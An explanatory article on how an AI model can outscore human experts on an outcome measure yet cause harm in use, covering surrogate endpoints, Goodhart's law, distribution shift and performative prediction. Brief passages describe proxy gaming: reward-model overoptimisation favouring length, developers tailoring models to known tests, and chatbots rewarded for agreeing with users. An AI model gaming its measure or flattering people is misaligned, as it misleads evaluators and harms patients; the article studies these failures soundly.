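# When a Model Beats Humans on the Measured Outcome but Does Harm in Use

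## What it means to beat humans on an outcome measure

Researchers often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) model by giving it the same task as human experts and comparing the results. The task may be to diagnose a patient from hospital notes, find a tumour on a scan or predict which defendants will offend again. The outcome measure is the quantity researchers record to decide who did better. The intended goal is what the people affected want from the decision, such as recovering from an illness or living in a safe neighbourhood. When the outcome measure captures only part of the intended goal, a model can outscore the experts and still leave people worse off.

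Some studies compare the model alone with humans alone. Others compare humans who have the model's help with humans who do not, and randomised trials assign that help by chance. A result from one type of comparison does not carry over to the other, because a model that reads scans well by itself adds nothing for a radiologist who ignores it.

### From choosing cases to testing the difference

A study published in *Science* on 30 April 2026 is an example of such a comparison. Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley, Zahir Kanjee and colleagues tested a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text, on physicians' reasoning tasks. Most of the study used hard diagnostic cases, which doctors have used to test medical computing for more than 65 years. One part instead compared second opinions from the model and from human experts on randomly selected emergency-room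 patients, according to the abstract in Medical Brief.

The researchers first choose the cases. Random selection keeps them from picking, knowingly or not, patients on whom one side does well. Smithsonian Magazine reported that before this study, AI had done well at diagnosis only on curated case studies.

Researchers also choose the humans and the conditions under which they work. In the emergency-room comparison, the humans were two experienced physicians, and the model had only the electronic health records that physicians had at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Many comparisons describe the human side in far less detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated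 a time limit for the humans. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model that "beats humans" was compared with people who were rushed.

The outcome measure for the emergency patients was the share of cases with a correct or nearly correct diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports 67% for the model and 55% for the physicians. Someone had to decide what counted as nearly correct. The measure also gives every case the same weight, whether a fever comes from seasonal flu or life-threatening sepsis. A measure that counted only missed emergencies might have ranked the model and the physicians differently on the same answers.

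Most studies record several measures, so researchers name one in advance as the primary outcome, which decides the study's main question. The rest are secondary outcomes. In the July 2026 protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the primary outcome is whether a physician correctly identifies at least one of five findings, such as a collapsed lung, judged against a thoracic radiologist's reading. Primary outcomes have to be defined this exactly. *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline adopted by the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats even "mortality" as too vague by itself. Researchers must state whether they will compare the proportions alive at a fixed date or the whole pattern of survival times.

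Then the researchers collect and grade the results. If grading takes judgement, the graders should not know whether an answer came from the model or a human. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) cites a review of medical trials in which assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured in odds ratios, by 36% compared with assessors who did not.

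The last step is to test the difference. Its size, here 12 percentage points, is called the effect size. In a sample of 25 patients, 12 points would be three diagnoses, a difference chance could easily produce. In a sample of 2,500 it would be 300, which chance is much less likely to produce. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that there is no true difference and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. If the difference meets the preset standard, the side it favours has shown statistical superiority on the outcome measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard of 0.5% for novel claims about the effects of AI.

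Researchers sometimes aim to show only non-inferiority, which means that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin they fixed in advance. Failing to find a difference does not establish non-inferiority, because small studies miss many real differences.

### A numerical example

The review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* lists the counts from a study in which Cao and colleagues compared a model with local radiologists. The study included 76 cases with the condition and 3,629 without it. The accuracy, false-alarm and precision figures below are calculated from the review's counts.

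| | Model | Local radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 76 (sensitivity) | 70 (92.1%) | 25 (32.9%) |
| Non-cases cleared, of 3,629 (specificity) | 3,431 (94.5%) | 3,604 (99.3%) |
| False alarms | 198 | 25 |
| Correct readings, of 3,705 (accuracy) | 3,501 (94.5%) | 3,629 (97.9%) |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 70 of 268 (26%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that a reader clears. The model led the radiologists by 59 percentage points on sensitivity, and the review lists it as superior. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for that lead. The study used McNemar's test, which takes only the cases where the model and the radiologists disagreed and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The model missed six cases with the condition, so the radiologists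 found at most six that it did not. If they found all six, the disagreements would split 51 to 6 in the model's favour, and fair coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than once in a billion tries.

By the same reasoning, the radiologists' lead on specificity is also far larger than chance would explain. Each side was statistically superior on one measure, so the label "AI superior" depends on which measure is used.

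The radiologists would have won on accuracy, the share of all readings that are correct. But accuracy is a poor guide here because only 2% of the cases had the condition. Anyone who declared every scan clear without looking would have been right 3,629 times out of 3,705, exactly as often as the radiologists were. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, warn radiologists that accuracy has this weakness when one group is much larger than the other.

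Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the reader sets the threshold between suspicious and clear. Many models give a score instead of a verdict, and a lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

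AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A hospital has to choose one threshold and accept the resulting misses and false alarms, which is why Klontzas and colleagues hold that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning.

A statistically superior result may also be too small to matter. With enough cases, a test will detect a gain of a tenth of a percentage point. Medical researchers therefore use the term "minimal clinically important difference" for the smallest improvement that would lead a patient or doctor to accept a new treatment. Researchers seldom consider it as they should. Heneghan and colleagues cite a review of 57 dementia drug trials, fewer than half of which discussed the clinical significance of their results.

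### Why researchers fix the measure beforehand

A 5% standard allows one false positive in twenty tests where there is nothing to find. That is tolerable for a single test, but the risk grows quickly if researchers run many tests and report whichever one succeeds. The probability that a single test gives no false positive is 0.95. For 20 independent tests, the probability that none of them does is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

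1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

If a study tests 20 independent outcomes and there is no true effect on any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) works through this calculation for a study of 20 genes, and the same calculation applies to 20 ways of scoring a model against doctors.

The 64% includes differences in either direction. A company advertising its model cares only about differences in the model's favour, which each test produces by luck 2.5% of the time. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts only these and puts the chance of at least one at about 22% for ten independent outcomes. The same formula gives about 40% for twenty. Outcomes in real studies tend to be correlated, since a doctor who finds more tumours also finds more large tumours, and this can lower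 these percentages.

Researchers can correct for this by using a stricter threshold for each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 outcomes is tested at 0.25%. Researchers can also base the main conclusion on a single outcome. In E9, the FDA generally recommends one primary outcome, written into the protocol before the trial begins. It considers redefining that outcome almost always unacceptable once researchers have seen who received which treatment. Researchers defeat this safeguard when they replace the announced outcome with another, a practice called outcome switching.

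All of this protects readers against a measure picked because it came out well, but not against one that was wrong from the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a causal effect on a poorly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question". Heneghan and colleagues also treat badly chosen outcomes and selectively reported outcomes as separate faults. Their example of a bad choice comes from a well-conducted trial of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, which found that it effectively lowered blood glucose. The drug later left the European Union market because it increased cardiovascular events. Fixing blood glucose as the measure, however carefully, would not have revealed that harm.

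### Three gaps between a test and its use

A model can beat humans on an outcome measure but not in practice because the measure differs from the intended goal, the test cases differ from real ones, or using the model changes the conditions in which people use it.

The gap between an outcome measure and the intended goal is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Researchers may record a proxy, a variable that stands in for something hard to observe, as arrests stand in for crimes. In medicine the usual proxy is a surrogate endpoint, such as blood glucose. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* defines it as an endpoint that stands in for directly measuring whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. Other studies record a process outcome,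 such as the quality of a treatment plan, which describes what the doctors did rather than what happened to the patient. The primary outcome in the chest X-ray protocol is of this kind, because it counts a success when a physician spots the collapsed lung, whether or not the patient recovers. Recovery, disability and death are patient-important outcomes, meaning results that patients themselves care about.

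A measure can also be valid for what it covers but leave out a harm or benefit (an omitted payoff). Sensitivity includes the 45 additional cases that Cao and colleagues' model found but not its 173 additional false alarms, each of which can send a healthy person for further tests. Adding more outcomes to the measure does not always solve this problem. Some trials combine several events, such as strokes and deaths, into one composite outcome, and the summary sheet for the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* warns that a composite can look favourable despite harm on an important component.

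The gap between test cases and real cases is called distribution shift, and it can matter a lot when a disease is rare. Klontzas and colleagues note that in studies companies submit for regulatory approval, commonly about half the patients have the disease, because a study with a realistic share would need far more patients. With the sensitivity and specificity of the model above, about 94 of every 100 alarms would be right if half of all patients were ill. Among the cases that Cao and colleagues used, 26 of every 100 alarms were right. The model is equally good at telling the ill from the healthy in both settings, but a much larger share of people are healthy in the second, so more of the alarms are false. Real cases may also differ in kind. The emergency-room comparison used written records, but a doctor at the bedside also sees and hears the patient. Medical Brief quoted a caution that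 the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use". According to E9, no single trial can fully represent future users, whose hospitals, habits and period will differ.

Even a perfect measure on perfectly typical cases describes the world before people started to rely on the model. Doctors who receive its alarms every day may look less closely at the scans it clears, or order scans for patients they would not have scanned before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that AI tools can change the nature of the task. A programming test may measure syntax, logic and debugging as separate skills. Once an assistant does much of the work, these can merge into a single measure of whether the task got done, and scores from before and after no longer measure the same thing. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation as a social science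 measurement problem, uses the term consequential validity for the effects of measuring itself, both intended and unintended.

Each of these gaps can hide benefit as well as harm. E9 records many treatments that improved a surrogate but harmed patients, and also some that helped patients without measurably changing the surrogate. A coding assistant may show no effect in a trial that happens to use the tasks it handles badly. Doctors who work with a model for months may learn which of its alarms to distrust, and then do better with it than any early test suggested. A hospital that had chosen accuracy as its primary outcome would have rejected Cao and colleagues' model in favour of radiologists who missed 51 of the 76 cases.

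## Formal arguments: how a better score can go with more harm

A model that gets more cases right than doctors do can still cause more harm if its mistakes are worse. Suppose that doctors judge 1,000 randomly chosen cases and a model judges another 1,000, with these results:

| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 870 |
| Minor errors | 190 | 100 |
| Grave errors | 10 | 30 |

A minor error might lead to an unnecessary blood test, while a grave one might send a stroke patient home.

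If the outcome measure is the share of cases right, the model leads by 7 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. For the difference between these two shares it is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0165

or about 1.65 percentage points. The model's lead is therefore just over four standard errors, and two are usually enough for statistical superiority.

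To compare the harm, count a minor error as one unit and a grave error as k units:

Doctors: 190 + 10k

Model: 100 + 30k

The model makes 90 fewer minor errors than the doctors but 20 more grave ones, so it does more harm if a grave error is more than 4.5 times (90 ÷ 20) as bad as a minor one. If a grave error is 50 times as bad, the doctors' errors do as much harm as 690 minor errors, and the model's as much as 1,600.

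A larger test would not change this. With 100,000 cases on each side and the same error rates, the model would lead by 42 standard errors and still do more than twice the harm. A smaller test could hide the problem. With 300 cases on each side, the model's lead would be about 2.3 standard errors. The doctors would make about 3 grave errors and the model about 9, but that difference is only about 1.75 standard errors, so researchers would report that the model was superior on accuracy and that grave errors did not differ significantly.

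### Omitted payoffs

Severity is an omitted payoff in this example, because a count of right answers leaves it out. The same arithmetic covers any other omitted payoff. Write the intended goal, V, as the sum of a measured part, M, and an unmeasured part, U, all in the same units. The difference between using the model and using the doctors is then

ΔV = ΔM + ΔU

where Δ stands for the model's value minus the doctors'. The model wins the test if ΔM is positive. It leaves people worse off if the loss on U is larger than the gain on M. In the example, M subtracts one unit for every error, so the model gains 70. U subtracts the remaining k − 1 units for every grave error, so the model loses 20(k − 1), which is more than 70 once k passes 4.5.

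A p-value for the difference in M carries no information about U. Researchers may be almost certain that the model gains 70 units on M, but they need separate evidence that it does not lose more than 70 on U.

Omitted payoffs are common because developers train models on whatever an organisation has already recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as using supervisors' reviews to stand in for job performance and loan defaults for creditworthiness. The paper also re-examines earlier experiments on people working with models and finds that only a small fraction studied factors related to this kind of substitution.

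Child-protection hotlines in the United States are a real example. Call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate, and some agencies give them a model's risk score. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that the model predicts whether the child will be placed in foster care. Many children at risk need a different kind of help, and for some the social worker's visit reduces the danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high risk but whose risk did not show up in models trained on foster-care placement.

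An outcome measure of this kind can also make human experts look worse than they are. A call worker who sends help to a family that needs support, but not separation, makes a good decision that the measure counts as a false alarm. A judge deciding on bail may likewise weigh a defendant's job or children as well as the risk of another offence. But experts who depart from the measure may also be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that call workers who agree with each other may share a bias. The omitted payoff could therefore favour either the experts or the model, and finding out which requires measuring it.

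### Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint

A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so medical researchers often record a surrogate endpoint instead, such as whether tumours shrink. Patients whose tumours shrink may well live longer on average, but that does not establish that a drug that shrinks more tumours will lengthen more lives. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set out a condition under which researchers could draw that kind of conclusion.

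Under Prentice's definition, a variable is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. In simplified form, the condition is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Prentice requires that, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of the true outcome. For example, if tumour response is the surrogate for death, two patients whose tumours responded equally must face the same risk of death, whichever drug they took. The surrogate must also help to predict the true outcome.

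The condition fails if a treatment affects the outcome by any route that bypasses the surrogate. A cancer drug can shrink a tumour and still kill the patient through its side effects. For the same reason, a variable may be a good surrogate for one comparison but not another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare two blood-pressure drugs. It is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

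An exam score may be a fair guide to which of two doctors will treat patients better, since doctors who know more medicine have usually also spent more time with patients. When a doctor is compared with a language model, Prentice's condition requires that the two produce the same results for patients if they have the same exam score, and evidence about doctors alone cannot establish that they do.

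Few variables meet the condition exactly. Prentice considers whether "advanced" breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer as the outcome in screening trials. The category would have to be broad enough that cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that women inside it die at the same rate whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the category makes the second requirement harder to meet. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

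### The surrogate paradox

When Prentice's condition fails, a treatment can improve a marker of good health and damage health itself. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and suppose that on average

Marker = 10 + 2T

Health = Marker − 3T

Among patients who receive the same treatment, each extra point on the marker goes with one extra point of health. The treatment raises the marker from 10 to 12, but it also does 3 points of damage by another route. Health therefore falls from 10 to 9, though a trial that recorded only the marker would show only the improvement.

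More generally, suppose that the treatment raises the marker by a, each point of the marker adds b to health, and the treatment does damage c by other routes. Its total effect on health is

ab − c

The paradox occurs when c is larger than ab. If c is between zero and ab, the treatment helps, but less than the marker indicates. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, a marker of cardiac death, but increased cardiac deaths.

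The paradox does not even need a side effect. In the next example the treatment acts only through the marker, but two equally large groups of patients respond differently:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the treatment on the marker | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Effect on health of one more point on the marker | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Effect of the treatment on health | −4 | 0 | −2 |

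A treatment that raises a marker on average can make health worse, even if a higher marker improves health on average. This can happen when the treatment raises the marker only in the patients whom a higher marker harms. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in terms of average effects and proposes criteria for ruling it out that researchers can test on observed data.

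### Goodhart's law

In the examples so far, the model was fixed. In practice, developers build many models and keep the ones that score best, which can weaken the connection between the score and the intended goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about UK monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities try to use them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any case in which optimizing for a measure makes it less reliable.

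In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a better score can go with more harm. They call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional.** A high score is partly luck or some other error, so choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error. How much of the score is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Let G be a model's true value and X the error in its score, so that the score is M = G + X. Suppose that X averages zero and is independent of G. The best straight-line prediction of G from M has a slope equal to the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because X is independent of G, the covariance is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(X). If μ is the average true value of all the candidates, this gives

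expected G = μ + r(M − μ), where r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

So developers should expect a fraction r of a model's lead over the average candidate to be real. The formula is exact when G and X are both normally distributed.

Suppose the candidates' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On a test of 100 cases, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Then r = 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36. A model that scores 90% has an expected true accuracy of 80 + 0.36 × 10 = 83.6%. If doctors' true accuracy is 85%, the chosen model appears to beat them by 5 points but is probably slightly worse. With 1,000 test cases, r rises to about 0.85 and the model's expected accuracy rises to 88.5%.

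Testing on more cases reduces only the random part of the error. Some models may be good at exam questions in ways that do not help them with patients, and adding more exam questions does not change this part of X.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building AI systems, considers the regressional form the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows r can correct for it. The top scorer is also still the best bet among candidates whose scores are equally reliable. On these assumptions, selection leads to disappointment more often than to harm. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because selection doesn't change the relationship between score and goal in the formula.

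Selection becomes more dangerous when the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive what happens when the two vary together with covariance C. For very high scores, the fraction that is real becomes

(Var(G) + C) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2C)

They show that if the goal varies more than the error, choosing ever higher scores still improves the goal. If it varies less, the fraction can be negative. With Var(G) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and C = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts a goal value 0.25 points lower. This could happen if patients rated chatbots highly for agreeing with them, and the chatbots that agreed most also corrected the fewest dangerous mistakes.

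*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines errors that follow a power law, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. If extreme errors are more common than equally extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research into how often real metrics have such errors, because this determines how much the result matters in practice.

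In the **extremal** form, the connection between a proxy and the goal may hold over the usual range but not far outside it. Lowering a diabetic patient's blood glucose helps, but lowering it too far can cause a coma. Suppose the goal G depends on the proxy M as G = M − M²/20. Researchers who had seen only values of M between 0 and 2 would find that G rises almost one for one with M. But G peaks at M = 10, falls back to zero at M = 20 and is negative after that. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sudden.

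In the **causal** case, two things go together without one producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising language models against a learned score, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better. If the learned score favours length, optimising for that score gives longer answers that are no more informative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simpler example, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything.

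**Adversarial.** Other people may have their own reasons to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may be a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the number of cobras rose. A company selling a diagnostic model has a similar incentive. If it knows how hospitals will test the model, it can train the model on cases that closely resemble the test, and the score will rise whether or not patients benefit.

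Fixing the outcome measure in advance does not protect against Goodhart's law. It may make the problem worse if researchers also publish the measure early, because developers then have time to tailor their models to it.

### How an average can hide a loss in one group

Return to the doctors with 800 of 1,000 cases right and the model with 870, but this time treat all errors as equally bad. The cases might break down like this:

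| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group, 900 patients | 720 right (80%) | 810 right (90%) |
| Smaller group, 100 patients | 80 right (80%) | 60 right (60%) |
| All patients | 800 right (80%) | 870 right (87%) |

The average gain is each group's change multiplied by its share of the patients:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 percentage points

Patients in the smaller group are twice as likely to get a wrong diagnosis from the model as from the doctors. Even if the model got all 100 of these cases wrong, it would still beat the doctors overall, with 810 correct diagnoses to their 800.

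Researchers can find a loss like this by reporting results for each group, if they know which groups to look at and have enough patients in them. In a test with only 20 patients from the smaller group, the doctors would be expected to get 16 right and the model 12, a difference that chance could well produce.

Reporting results by group does not help if the measure itself is biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a system that used predicted healthcare costs to choose patients for extra care. In the United States, Black patients often have considerably lower costs than equally ill white patients. A model could therefore predict costs equally well for both groups and yet put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the patients' health, which the outcome measure leaves out.

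Averages can hide benefits too. A model that helps patients with rare diseases may show no overall gain because most patients have common ones.

### When a proxy is safe to use

Prentice's condition gives part of a guarantee. If it holds, the average outcome under a treatment depends only on how the treatment spreads patients over the values of the surrogate:

average Y under T = sum over all values s of (average Y at s) × (share of patients at s under T)

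A treatment cannot make the average outcome worse if the true outcome improves with every step up the surrogate scale and if, for every point on the scale, at least as many patients are above it with the treatment as without. A higher average on the surrogate is not enough, because some patients may rise a little while others fall to a dangerous level. The guarantee also covers only the average outcome across patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs an example where the paradox still occurs for individuals even though Prentice's condition is satisfied.

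A proxy can be useful without meeting the condition exactly. In the expression ab − c, the treatment helps as long as c, the damage by other routes, stays below ab. Researchers who can put an upper limit on that damage, such as by recording side effects directly, can rely on the proxy for the direction of the effect even if it exaggerates the size.

Researchers can also check a proxy against past trials that recorded both the proxy and the true outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* stresses the importance of this "trial-level" evidence. Each trial provides estimates of the treatment's effects on both. If large effects on the proxy have regularly come with large effects on the true outcome, researchers can estimate how large a gain on the proxy must be to predict any real benefit. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this idea to language-model systems and the tests developers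 run before release.

Past trials are only a guide to treatments that work in similar ways. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes ways to estimate the risk of the paradox in a new study that measures only a surrogate validated in an earlier one. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) warns that existing methods for estimating this risk rely on strong assumptions, such as linear relationships and normal distributions. If a new AI model raises its score in a way that no earlier model did, even a long record of the score predicting outcomes well may not apply to it.

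How hard developers optimise the proxy also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will face in use, and that stronger optimisation does not always make results worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves for idealised agents that, even with very little information about the true goal, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It also proves that, in the same idealised setting, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe. The theorem does not identify the helpful proxy or specify how much capability is too much for a particular hospital or court.

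Sometimes the relative importance of the parts of the goal doesn't matter. If the model in the opening example had made 8 grave errors instead of 30, along with its 100 minor ones, it would have made fewer errors of both kinds than the doctors, and so done less harm at every value of k.

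## Formal arguments: how deployment changes what was measured

The arguments so far were about comparing a model with doctors on a fixed set of patients. Once a hospital uses the model, the hospital's patients may differ from those in the test, and the model's predictions may change what happens to them. Either can cancel the model's lead over doctors, even if the outcome measure captures everything that matters.

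### Shifts that happen without the model

Let X be the information a model receives about a case, such as age and test results, and Y the outcome it predicts. A distribution shift is a change in how often each combination of X and Y occurs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts these changes into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

In a covariate shift, the mix of cases P(X) changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a hospital may use a model on young patients after its developers trained it on elderly ones. The model can be as accurate as before on each type of patient and still do worse overall. In the earlier example with two groups, the model got 90% of the larger group right and 60% of the smaller one, while doctors got 80% of both. The smaller group made up 10% of the test. If it makes up a share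 s of the patients at another hospital, the model gets (90 − 30s)% of cases right, which is worse than the doctors once s exceeds one third. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that many users cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures for reasons like this.

In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes. People who have the outcome look the same as before, and so do people who don't, so P(X | Y) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. At a hospital where 20% have it, the model may underestimate the risk. Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to multiply each patient's odds by

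(20/80) ÷ (10/90) = 2.25

A predicted risk of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The corrected odds are about 0.96, which is a risk of 49%. The correction raises every patient's risk but keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same and does not show that the risks were wrong. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients remained stable over nine years while the predicted risks moved away from the actual rates.

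In a concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for detecting shifts, gives the example of a new treatment that alters the course of a disease. A model might still predict a 40% chance of death for patients whose risk the treatment has cut to 20%. Records from before the treatment don't show its effect, so developers need new outcomes to correct the model.

### Why rare outcomes produce false alarms

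Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 people:

| | Half have the disease | 0.5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 50 |
| Cases found | 4,500 | 45 |
| False alarms | 500 | 995 |
| Alarms that are right | 90% | 4.3% |

The same result follows from a short formula:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of having the disease × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

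The last factor is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 199 become only 9 to 199.

A change in prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, can also reverse a comparison with humans. Suppose the model finds 90% of cases and clears 90% of healthy people, while doctors find 70% of cases and clear 99% of healthy people. The model classifies 90% of people correctly at any prevalence, but the doctors' accuracy rises from 84.5% when half the people are ill to 98.9% when 0.5% are. At the lower prevalence, the model would find 45 cases among 10,000 people to the doctors' 35, but it would also raise about 900 more false alarms. Whether ten more cases are worth 900 needless follow-ups depends on the disease and on what the follow-up involves.

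Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, measured this effect in the RARE25 competition. Eleven teams built models to spot early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The winning model had an AUROC of 0.920. At the threshold where it caught 90% of the abnormal images, 32% of its alarms were right on the full test set, in which about one image in eight was abnormal. The organisers then resampled the images to have 100 normal ones for each abnormal one, the ratio they expect in routine check-ups. On the resampled images, 3.5% of the winning model's alarms were right, or about 28 false alarms for every true one, and no team's model reached 4%.

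The competition also showed that a model can do worse on images from elsewhere. One team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 when trained on some of the public images and tested on the rest, but it scored 0.771 on a separate development set. The public images came from two hospitals, and the organisers' private images came from twelve.

Hospitals can respond to a change in prevalence by recalibrating the model and choosing a new threshold, though neither step makes the model better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes a procedure for both steps after finding miscalibrated predictions and poor decision thresholds across 30 medical imaging tasks.

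The 4.3% figure may be too low, because it is based on specificity staying the same when disease is rarer. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity sometimes fell as prevalence rose, by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage point of prevalence. At the lower rate, a specificity of 90% in a sample where half the people are ill would be about 95% where 0.5% are ill, and about 8% of alarms would be right. Jaspers and colleagues also describe a well-established human tendency to overlook rare targets. Doctors may therefore miss more cases in practice than in a test where disease is common, which would favour the model.

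### When predictions change outcomes

People may also react to the model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) lists strategic behaviour in response to predictions, along with distribution shift, as a threat to a model's reliability. But predictions can affect outcomes without anyone gaming the model. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the quickest road, that road may become the slowest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects the idea that such effects are just Goodhart's law.

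Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people act on it. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case Z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the cases used to judge them. A test on past records, by contrast, holds the cases fixed.

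A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the cases that it produces itself, in which case retraining on those cases gives the same model again. The two can differ, as an adaptation of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-toss example to bank loans shows. Suppose the bank charges more interest to borrowers whom its model considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. For one group of borrowers,

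default rate = 70% + 0.2 × (predicted rate − 50%)

If the bank predicts that 70% of borrowers will default, 74% do. If it then retrains the model to predict 74%, 74.8% default. With repeated retraining, the figures settle at 75%, where the model is stable because its prediction matches the default rate.

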